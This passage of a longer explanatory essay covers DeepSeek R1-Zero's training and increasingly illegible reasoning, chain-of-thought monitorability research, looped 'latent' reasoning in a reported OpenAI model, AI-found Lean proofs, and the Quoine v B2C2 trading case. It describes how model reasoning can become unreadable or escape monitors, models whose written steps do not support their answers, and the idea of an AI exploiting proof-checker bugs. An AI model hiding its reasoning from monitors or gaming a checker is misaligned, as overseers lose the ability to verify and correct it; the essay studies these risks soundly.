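Here ρᵢ is the probability that the adjusted model would write answer i, divided by the probability before the adjustment. The "clip" limits this ratio's effect. If ε were 0.2, training would reward making a right answer up to 1.2 times as likely, but would give no further reward beyond that. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β, which DeepSeek set at 0.001, determines how strongly training penalizes that movement.

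The advantage applies to the whole answer, reasoning included. Suppose one of the two right answers is a page of clear English, while the other switches into Chinese halfway through and contains a line of gibberish. Both get +1, so the algorithm makes the gibberish more likely along with the rest of that answer, because the reward doesn't depend on readability.

Only the penalty D kept the model's writing near human writing, since the first reference copy was the base model. But the penalty had a small weight, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps in a run of 10,400. After the first replacement, the penalty discouraged sudden changes of style but did little to stop gradual ones.

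### A higher score and a messier text

DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for high school students in which every answer is a number. The share of problems that R1-Zero solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%, well above the average for human competitors.

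The model's answers also grew to thousands of tokens during training, without any instruction to reason for longer, and its score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200. It learned to check its results and try other methods. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reviewing its work. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the model stops partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and starts the derivation again.

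The reward made R1-Zero recheck its work more often, but the model had already learned the words for rechecking in pretraining, and very likely the habit as well. R1-Zero is good evidence of how a model's writing changes when nothing rewards it for staying readable. It is much weaker evidence of how a machine would reason if it had never seen human text.

Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. They suggest that the mixing occurred because the pretraining text was mostly in those two languages. A bilingual mathematician could presumably follow much of it, so mixed languages alone would not make the reasoning incomprehensible in the sense that the 550-move chess win is.

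### The repair and its cost

DeepSeek released a second model, DeepSeek-R1, at the same time, and put back some of the human input to make it. The company first had the base model imitate several thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. It then ran reinforcement learning with an additional reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

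If the same four answers are entirely in English except the second right answer, which is 70% English, their scores without the format points are 2, 1, 1 and 1.7. The all-English right answer then has an advantage of about +1.31, and the mixed one about +0.63. The model still learns from the mixed answer, but about half as strongly.

DeepSeek then put the model through another round of imitation, which included writing and other general tasks, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of this input did not come directly from people. The network that scored helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of answers, and another DeepSeek model had judged which answer in each pair was better.

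Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | After the human-style examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (% correct) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high school olympiad 2024 (% correct) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (% correct) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
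| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions (% correct) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

Imitating people made the model much worse at competition mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later training recovered the loss on AIME, and the final R1 was far better than R1-Zero at programming contests and at following instructions. But R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the science questions, and more than nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad.

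Those gaps can't be attributed to readability alone, because the two models differ in several other ways. Better evidence comes from a separate comparison in which DeepSeek trained with and without the language reward. The reward caused what Guo and colleagues call "a slight degradation in the model's performance". DeepSeek kept it anyway because people preferred the result, even though the company was competing hard on test scores.

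The language reward is also a crude measure of readability, since it only counts words. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has written strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which would get the highest score because every word is English.

### Shorthand or noise

Text like o3's has two main explanations. It might be a private shorthand, in which familiar words have taken on new meanings that help the model reach its answer. Or it might be noise that doesn't affect the answer, which training never removed because nothing penalised it.

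A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on chains of thought, argues that the strange wording in o3's reasoning is noise. The commenter says an efficient language would hardly repeat the same word several times in a row, and o3's style may have drifted because nothing kept its writing humanlike. A commenter on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* takes the opposite view, saying that such text "has its own structure that you can learn if you tried".

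Meaningless text could survive R1-Zero's training. If a model writes a meaningless phrase in a right answer, the phrase gets the same positive advantage as the steps that led to the answer. This should mostly cancel out over many updates, since the phrase will appear in wrong answers too, but nothing in the training specifically removes a harmless phrase. The case for shorthand is weaker for R1-Zero, because shorthand is most useful when space is limited. R1-Zero's answers got longer during training, which had no penalty for length until they reached the limit.

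Researchers could delete the odd passages and check whether the model still gets the right answer. But a drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret, because gaps in the text might make the model do badly whatever the missing words meant.

If the odd text is noise, a reader can skip it without losing anything, but if it is a shorthand, it contains part of the reason for the answer. People may be able to learn that shorthand, just as a Hanabi player could in principle learn a program's conventions.

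There is also doubt about how common the problem is. The 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* scored the text that R1 wrote while answering GPQA questions, with higher scores for less legible text. The average was 4.30, and 29.4% of the examples scored above 7. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the test with the paper's own code, changing only the company whose servers ran R1. The average fell to 2.30, and no example scored above 5. Both companies apparently stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, so precision does not explain the difference. A second researcher had trouble reproducing the R1 result too.

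Training cannot explain a difference between two copies of the same trained model, so some of the illegible text in the first test probably came from the way one company ran R1 rather than from reinforcement learning. The finding may still hold for other models. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* mentions gibberish in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, but concludes that models still mostly reason in a way people can understand.

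In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, AI safety researcher Korbak (2025) is similarly unsure. He expects that heavy reinforcement learning might make chains of thought drift away from readable English, and says models already use some words in unusual ways. He thinks it is unclear how much this hinders readers.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Researchers can at least study the text a model writes, even when it is strange. But a model can also reach an answer through internal calculation that it never writes down, which researchers call *latent reasoning*.

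All language models do some of this. Nearly all of them are *transformers*, a type of neural network that passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers to choose each token. A transformer with 60 layers can carry out at most 60 layers' worth of successive steps before it has to produce a token. If a problem needs more steps, the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back in with the rest of the text, and continue from there. This is why Korbak says that transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult problems, and why he thinks people "got lucky" with the design. The model relies partly on these written steps to reach its answer, so they are more likely to be informative than an explanation it composes afterwards.

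A *looped transformer*, or transformer with *recurrent depth*, weakens this constraint by running some of its layers several times before choosing a token. If the middle 20 of those 60 layers ran four times each, the model could take 120 steps between tokens. Each loop passes a long list of numbers to the next, with no words for anyone to read.

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used this technique in its GPT-6 Astra model. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, describes it as a way to save computing power and says that OpenAI applied it to only part of the model. OpenAI researchers complained that the report had caused undue alarm. They said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming that Astra uses some looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promised to share more details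 of the design later.

Several critics worried less about Astra than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct an incident involving OpenAI's models that July.

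*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), comes closest to putting that red line in writing. It calls readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. *Monitorability* here means how well people can tell what a model is doing, or is about to do, from the text it writes. The paper's co-authors include Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the paper asked developers to measure monitorability and report the results, and that the European Union's code of practice for AI models turns this into a report to the EU's AI Office.

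*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, a document about the model's safety, as saying that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about the model's misbehaviour than those of earlier models did. This does not show that looping caused the decline. Pachocki said he expected models' reasoning to become harder to read for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture.

### Better prediction of human text

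Two months later, Pachocki and his colleagues at OpenAI published evidence on those reasons in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The paper examines the influence of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. Monitorability is hard to measure directly, so the researchers used two stand-ins, which were how well a model reasons without writing a chain of thought and how far it can shape its chain of thought on request (*controllability*).

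The quality of pretraining has a standard measure called *perplexity*. If a model reads a text of N tokens and gives each actual next token a probability pₜ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pₜ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and most of what base models learn to predict is text that people wrote.

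OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing anything down. Some changes to architecture also improved this ability. So Pachocki was right that the difficulty does not depend on architecture, but architecture can add to it.

This finding doesn't fit well with the idea that AI systems become harder to explain as they move away from human data. These models needed to write less of their reasoning where people could read it because they had learned human data better, not because they had moved away from it. This is probably because human writing skips steps. A textbook may go straight from a problem to its solution, and a model that has to predict the solution does better if it can work out the missing steps internally.

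Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also describes tests of the same ability, using 43 benchmarks on which models had to work without a chain of thought. It reports the results as a *time horizon*, the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that these abilities correlate strongly with perplexity, and calls on other developers to publish the comparison, as OpenAI has.

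A correlation leaves some doubt about the cause. Developers usually lower perplexity by building larger models and training them for longer, and a larger model may have more layers to calculate with before it writes each token. Size could therefore improve both a model's knowledge of human text and its capacity for silent calculation. Which of the two is the cause may not matter much in practice, since developers are unlikely to pursue one without the other.

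When a model reasons in writing, the human text it learned from constrains how it reasons. Redwood Research raises the possibility that silent reasoning, without that constraint, could drift further from human patterns of thought. If so, human data would still shape what the model says but have less and less influence on how it reaches its answers. A time horizon cannot test this, because it measures how much a model can do silently, not how the model does it.

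### What reinforcement learning does to the written reasoning

The OpenAI study gives a better picture of reinforcement learning than one might expect after R1-Zero. It links reinforcement learning to the second stand-in, and finds that both reinforcement learning and training on model-written text *can* increase a model's control over its chain of thought. More control is a bad sign for explanation, because if a model can change what it writes to suit an instruction and still get the right answer, the answer probably depends less on what it writes.

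By contrast, OpenAI had reported in March 2026 that controllability rose somewhat with model size but fell quickly with more training after pretraining. That later training usually includes reinforcement learning. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on the kind of training, but together they give no simple rule for how reinforcement learning affects controllability.

Some effects of reinforcement learning are helpful. R1-Zero wrote more as it trained, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, another OpenAI study, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines earlier reports that reasoning text becomes more informative early in training on right answers, with no reward for it. It finds that this happens only with suitable data. Varied problems and instruction-following examples made a large difference.

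Rewarding right answers can also leave a model's reasoning readable but wrong. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained small models with the same algorithm that DeepSeek used, sometimes on as few as eight problems. A Qwen model with extra pretraining in mathematics took 302 steps to get close to its maximum reward, and its score on a separate mathematics test rose by 29.7 percentage points. A Llama model without that extra pretraining largely memorised the training problems, getting close to its maximum reward in 55 steps but gaining only 10.8 points on the test.

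Models that learned this quickly often wrote steps that did not support their answers. The reward could not penalize this, because a right answer scores 1 however the model got it. A reader who checked only for fluency would have missed it.

Rahman and colleagues could fix the problem before reinforcement learning began by training a Llama base model to imitate solutions with the reasoning written out. The model's reasoning steps then supported its answers more often, and it did better on new problems. Imitating the same solutions without the reasoning did not work. More pretraining on mathematics strengthened the effect but could not replace the worked examples.

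DeepSeek's decision to skip imitation seems less likely to suit other models. R1-Zero could do without worked examples partly because its very large base model had already been trained on so many of them. The Llama model had much less to build on, and giving it reasoning to imitate improved both its results and its explanations.

### Training for informative reasoning

If training can make a model's reasoning less readable, developers may also be able to train for readability. R1's language reward was an early, simple attempt. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a more ambitious one, an added training stage that rewards the chain of thought for being informative about the model's output.

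They measure this with *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the chain of thought and Y the output, then

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output beforehand and H(Y | C) is what remains after reading the chain of thought. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose any of four answers. The uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If its reasoning narrows the choice to two equally likely answers, 1 bit remains and the reasoning was worth 1 bit. If the reasoning settles the answer, it was worth 2. The method needs no labelled examples and no separate judge of the text, so it avoids the weakness that put DeepSeek off neural reward models.

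Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried the method on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative after other training, such as training that compressed them. All three improved. In models without such damage, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict, from the text and from probes of the model's internal activity, and the reasoning affected the final answer more.

This is encouraging for those who fear that better models must reason unreadably, but mutual information doesn't measure readability. A chain of thought written in a consistent private code, or one that only stated the answer without giving reasons, could be as informative, in the mathematical sense, as one in plain English. Adding something like R1's language reward would discourage the private code but not the answer without reasons.

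## Machine-made proofs: correct results that people do not yet understand

A language model's reasoning can read well without supporting its answer, and a reader may not notice. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by having the model write its reasoning in a formal language, so that software can check every step and nobody has to trust the model. In 2026 AI systems used this method to settle some of the best-known open questions in mathematics. One result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, was far too long for anyone to read.

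### How Lean checks a proof

Most of these proofs are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author defines the terms, states the theorem and gives the steps of the proof. To prove that the square of an odd number is odd, for example, the author first defines n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Then

n² = (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

so n² has the required form, with 2k² + 2k in place of k. Lean's *kernel*, a small program at its core, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic.

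The kernel doesn't require a proof to explain why a result is true. For example, one way to prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 is to add them one at a time. Another is to pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Lean accepts both proofs, but only the second shows a reader why the total is 5,050 and how to find the total for 1 to 1,000.

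De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish logical proofs, which a mechanical procedure can check, from intelligible proofs, which give people ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because no mathematician could write a very complicated logical proof without first seeing roughly why the theorem was true. AI systems can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible.

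### AlphaProof and the move away from human proofs

Lean also supplies a reward for reinforcement learning without a human judge, since a proof either passes or fails. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which uses this reward much as AlphaZero used the result of a game. A half-finished proof is like a position on the board, each new step is a move, and a complete proof is a win. By the end of training, AlphaProof had produced about a thousand proofs for every human proof it started from.

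The problems AlphaProof trained on still came from people. A version of Google's Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. A bad translation did little harm in training, because it still gave AlphaProof something to prove or disprove. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where a bad translation would have meant solving the wrong problem, people wrote the Lean statements by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that their combined score matched that of a silver medallist.

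The AI systems behind the 2026 results are only partly independent of human knowledge. They are language models that learned from human text, including much published mathematics, before any reinforcement learning. Mathematicians also steered some of the work. Anthropic said such models can "extend the impact and reach of mathematicians' ideas" when it wrote about its model Claude's earlier result on the Riemann zeta function.

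### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns *polynomial maps*, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Some of these maps are reversible near every point, meaning that nearby inputs always give different outputs. A map has this property if its *Jacobian determinant*, a quantity calculated from its rates of change, is never zero. The conjecture held that such a map must also be reversible overall, so that no two inputs, however far apart, give the same output.

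In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's Fable model. It sends (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map passes the local test. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking this takes only school algebra. At the second point, xy is −3/2, so the first coordinate of the output is (−1/2)³ × 13/2 + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the example in Isabelle, another proof checker, on the day of the announcement.

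Checking the formula does not show why it works. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, complained to Fortune (2026) that AI gives mathematicians the "how" without the "why". The mathematician Terence Tao worked through the formula in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The formula looked improbable because about 1,300 terms of the determinant have to vanish, while three general polynomials of this size have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

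By the time Tao wrote on 21 July, mathematicians already had a geometric explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q gives a cubic. For the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), L could be t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3, with Q the product of the other two factors. Because three pairs give the same cubic, the cubic alone does not determine L and Q. Locally, however, the multiplication is reversible. If L starts as t − 1 and the cubic changes very slightly, its roots stay close to 1, 2 and 3, and the root near 1 must still belong to L.

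The pairs form a space with too many dimensions, so the last step is to cut it down to three. For one kind of cut, the result is ordinary three-dimensional space under a change of coordinates, and the multiplication becomes Alpöge's map. Tao proves this by calculation but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which terms appear in the formula and leave its coefficients as an open problem, although Tao's construction produces both the terms and the coefficients.

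### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and its extension to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, it says, ζ(s) is zero only when the real part of s is 1/2. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers occur. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes there are below x is never wrong by much more than √x log x.

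On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and of a generalised version for related functions. He published it without a paper, as 17 million lines of Lean code. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version ran to about 60,000 pages.

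Checking it took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified four things:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement. Otherwise the code could, for example, have redefined ζ to make the statement trivially true.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof, so it does not depend on a bug in Lean's kernel.

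The last point became more pressing in 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. He had never seen one try unless someone asked it to. Breitner had just created one of the checkers, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

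Explaining the proof has taken longer. By 22 November the number theorist Michael Rubinstein had written a 265-page working guide, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The guide derives the hypothesis from an inequality about prime powers and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. A week later, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that left one essential bound unproved. Two weeks after the release, mathematicians could follow the outline, but these written accounts still depended on the Lean code for a central step.

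The proof contains new ideas, but much of its material comes from human mathematics. It adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for a simpler setting. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist who says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of that, and Alpöge had not mastered some of it when he released the proof. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the proof's length and breadth, and would remain even if a person had written it.

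A readable proof can still have problems. On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that readers using AI models had reported problems in it within about eight hours.

Publishing a readable version beside the Lean code does not necessarily help either. In September OpenAI released both for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two proofs did not correspond, according to Torres's summary of their paper. The written proof could still be right, but Lean had checked a different argument, so the written proof was in the same position as a post hoc explanation of a refused loan.

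### Yampolskiy's argument and the evidence of 2026

Yampolskiy argues that some decisions made by advanced AI systems will have no accurate explanation, and that people will be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations that do exist. He calls the first problem unexplainability and the second incomprehensibility.

A Lean proof shows completely and accurately why a theorem follows from the axioms, so the first half of the argument doesn't apply to that question. It does apply to the question of why Claude tried one step and not another, which nobody can answer. A refused loan applicant needs that kind of explanation because the lender's reasons may have been bad, but a mathematician can do without it because the proof is valid however Claude came to write it.

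The second half fitted the Riemann proof well on the day of its release. But people have since made progress, and understood most of the Jacobian counterexample within two days. In October Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Yampolskiy's attempted proof relied on the claim that some things resist compression, yet Sernau's version shows that over 99% of the original Riemann code was unnecessary.

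These cases don't refute Yampolskiy, who claims only that *some* explanations will be beyond people, as the explanation of the 550-move chess win already seems to be. The problems in these cases were also famous and attracted many experts, whereas most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October will get far less attention. People also had help from AI systems. Rubinstein wrote his guide with three of them, and Tao used a chatbot to confirm calculations. If readers come to need an AI to explain what another AI has proved, they will have to decide how far to trust its explanation.

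### Computer proofs that people designed

Mathematicians were arguing about unreadable proofs long before AI systems produced them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and they used a computer to rule out each one. Other mathematicians later cut the number to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a check of the whole proof in a language similar to Lean. For decades, nobody found a version short enough to check by hand.

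Appel and Haken could explain the strategy of their four colour proof from the start because they had devised it. Only the individual cases were too numerous to follow. With the Riemann proof, mathematicians had every step but had to work out the strategy afterwards. Human input made the four colour strategy easier to explain, although it did not make the computer's part of that proof any easier to read.

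Formal checking also used to come after the proof. Thomas Hales had already presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, when he started a project to formalise it. According to De Toffoli and Duede, he wanted to confirm that an argument people could understand but found hard to check was a genuine proof.

### Results first or understanding first

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they wrote that solving problems is a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding, and that AI companies had turned it into a benchmark. Solutions used to bring new methods, which mathematicians would discuss and simplify until students could learn them. The medallists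 feared that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts would leave no time for this process.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, changes over time. The classification of finite simple groups, which humans proved, takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. On this view, mathematicians can accept a verified result now and interpret it together later.

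The value of a result that nobody yet understands depends on what people need it for. In 1976 Gary Miller showed that, if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, a fast test can determine with certainty whether a number is prime. Alpöge's proof removes that condition, and a programmer can rely on the test without understanding the proof. By contrast, a bare answer to the Navier–Stokes problem would change little for weather forecasters, because, as Tao (2026) pointed out, they already have good methods for calculating the flow of fluids. Much of the benefit was supposed to come from the ideas people would need to solve the problem, and Tao worried that an AI solution could spoil it as a source of those ideas.

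### When checking can replace explanation

Checking can replace explanation only if someone can state exactly what counts as correct. For the Riemann hypothesis, that statement takes a few lines. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Volunteers copied it into a separate file so that people could read it without opening Alpöge's code. If those lines had contained a mistake, the proof could have been valid but proved the wrong theorem.

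Few decisions outside mathematics come with such a statement. A bank can specify that nobody whose debts exceed half their income gets a loan, and software can check that a lending program obeys. But the bank would struggle to write a similar rule for what makes a refusal fair. Engineers might prove that a warehouse robot never exceeds a certain speed near a person, but after an accident a judge would still have to decide whether reasonable care required a lower limit.

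## Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts when a program acts

A judge can find out why a program acted by questioning the person who wrote it. Two Singapore courts did this after a cryptocurrency trading program sold at about 250 times the market price. The Singapore International Commercial Court, in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), and the Court of Appeal, in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), both treated the programmer's knowledge as the knowledge that mattered. They could do this because a person had typed in the price that caused the dispute. What a court should do is much less clear when a program has learned behaviour that nobody chose.

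### How the trades happened

Quoine ran an exchange on which customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. B2C2, an English company, was a *market maker* there, meaning it continually offered both to buy and to sell and earned the difference between the two prices. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, wrote almost all of its trading program. The program calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It would fail if there were too few orders, so Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold.

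On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own market-making program, which accounted for about 98% of market-making trades on the exchange. The program could no longer read prices elsewhere and stopped placing new orders. Nobody noticed, because the warning message was switched off. Over the next six days the existing orders ran out.

Late on 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The software bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2's program sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, when the usual rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether would have brought about 12 bitcoin.

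Boonen emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Under Quoine's terms, a completed order was irreversible.

### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. Under a more flexible set of rules called *equity*, a court can also cancel a contract if the other side should have known about the mistake but didn't, provided it also behaved improperly. The leading case involved an online shop that accidentally priced a $3,854 laser printer at $66. Buyers who had ordered hundreds of them lost in court because they had realised the price was wrong.

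No person on either side knew about the trades until they were over. Quoine asked the trial judge, Simon Thorley, to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor that night and consider what they would have known. Thorley refused, because both sides had chosen to trade through programs. He compared B2C2's program to a kitchen blender, which has no purposes apart from the cook's. But a programmer, unlike a cook, makes his decisions before the machine runs, so the court had to ask what Boonen knew and intended when he wrote the relevant code.

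Boonen had first set the fallback price close to infinity, then lowered it to about 50 bitcoin, and in June 2016 to 10. Quoine's expert suggested that he had wanted to make trades at the fallback price more likely. Boonen admitted that he wanted the exchange to accept the orders and would have hoped to make a profit, but said his main concern was to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in a volatile market. Thorley believed him and found that he had no knowledge of a mistake, because he knew that somebody's error might trigger the fallback price but did not think that only an error could.

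Four of the five appeal judges agreed. They added that a court should consider what the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned at any time before the contract was made. Otherwise an owner who discovered that a program was exploiting a fault could leave it running without legal consequences. The court had to decide whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. It found no evidence that he did.

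The majority also found that the customers' mistake was about the circumstances, not a term of the contract, because they had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. This defeated the main version of the defence, but the judges still considered Boonen's knowledge because equity might cover a wider range of mistakes.

### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Lord Mance, thought the majority had set a test that Quoine could hardly ever meet. Boonen would have had to predict the particular breakdown, or believe that every possible trade at his price would be an error. Mance asked instead what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and found the answer in Boonen's own email. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have used equity to let Quoine cancel the trades.

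The majority replied that the parties had agreed to be bound by what their programs did and had not bargained for a chance to review the results. Certainty matters in a market like this one because a program may resell what it buys almost immediately. B2C2's program had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Quoine could also have protected itself with a term allowing it to cancel abnormal trades, as other exchanges did, and it added one that September.

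Mance's result seems fairer on these facts, since B2C2 recognised the cause of its windfall within hours. The majority's rule is easier for traders to rely on, but it gives owners little reason to stop their programs from profiting from other people's system failures.

### If nobody had chosen the price

Thorley limited his ruling to deterministic programs. He expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that might "be said to have a mind of its own". He also quoted a British judge, Lord Briggs, who was confident that courts could identify the governing mind of a robot as they do for a company.

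Determinism is an awkward test for deciding whether a programmer's knowledge counts. The Court of Appeal defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, and took this to mean that it does only what its programmer told it to do. AlphaZero's trained network always produces the same move probabilities for a given position, but nobody told it which moves to prefer. The judges could resolve the case because Boonen had picked the number 10 and could explain why.

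If B2C2 had instead used reinforcement learning, with profit as the reward, and the program had learned to charge 10 bitcoin whenever orders ran low, Boonen could have truthfully said that he had never considered such an offer. Under the majority's test, B2C2 would probably have won even more easily, because Boonen would have known less. Quoine's best hope would have been to show that Boonen later noticed the program profiting from errors and did nothing.

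Mance's test would still work because it does not depend on what the programmer foresaw, but it requires people to be able to recognise an error. That is easy with an absurd price and harder with a strategy as unfamiliar as AlphaGo's move 37, which might look like a malfunction when it is sound.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Philosophers were discussing this problem long before the Singapore trades. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines open such a gap, in three premises and a conclusion:

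1. People are justly responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently.
2. People control a machine only if they can predict what it will do. An operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave.
3. Nobody can predict the particular actions of a machine that changes its own rules while in use.
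4. Therefore nobody is justly responsible for those actions.

One of his examples is a lift system that uses reinforcement learning to reduce waiting times in an office tower. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually achieve the shortest average wait, but could not have predicted the executive's long wait. That wait is not necessarily a defect, because the system learns by trial and error in the building where it works, and some errors are part of how it improves.

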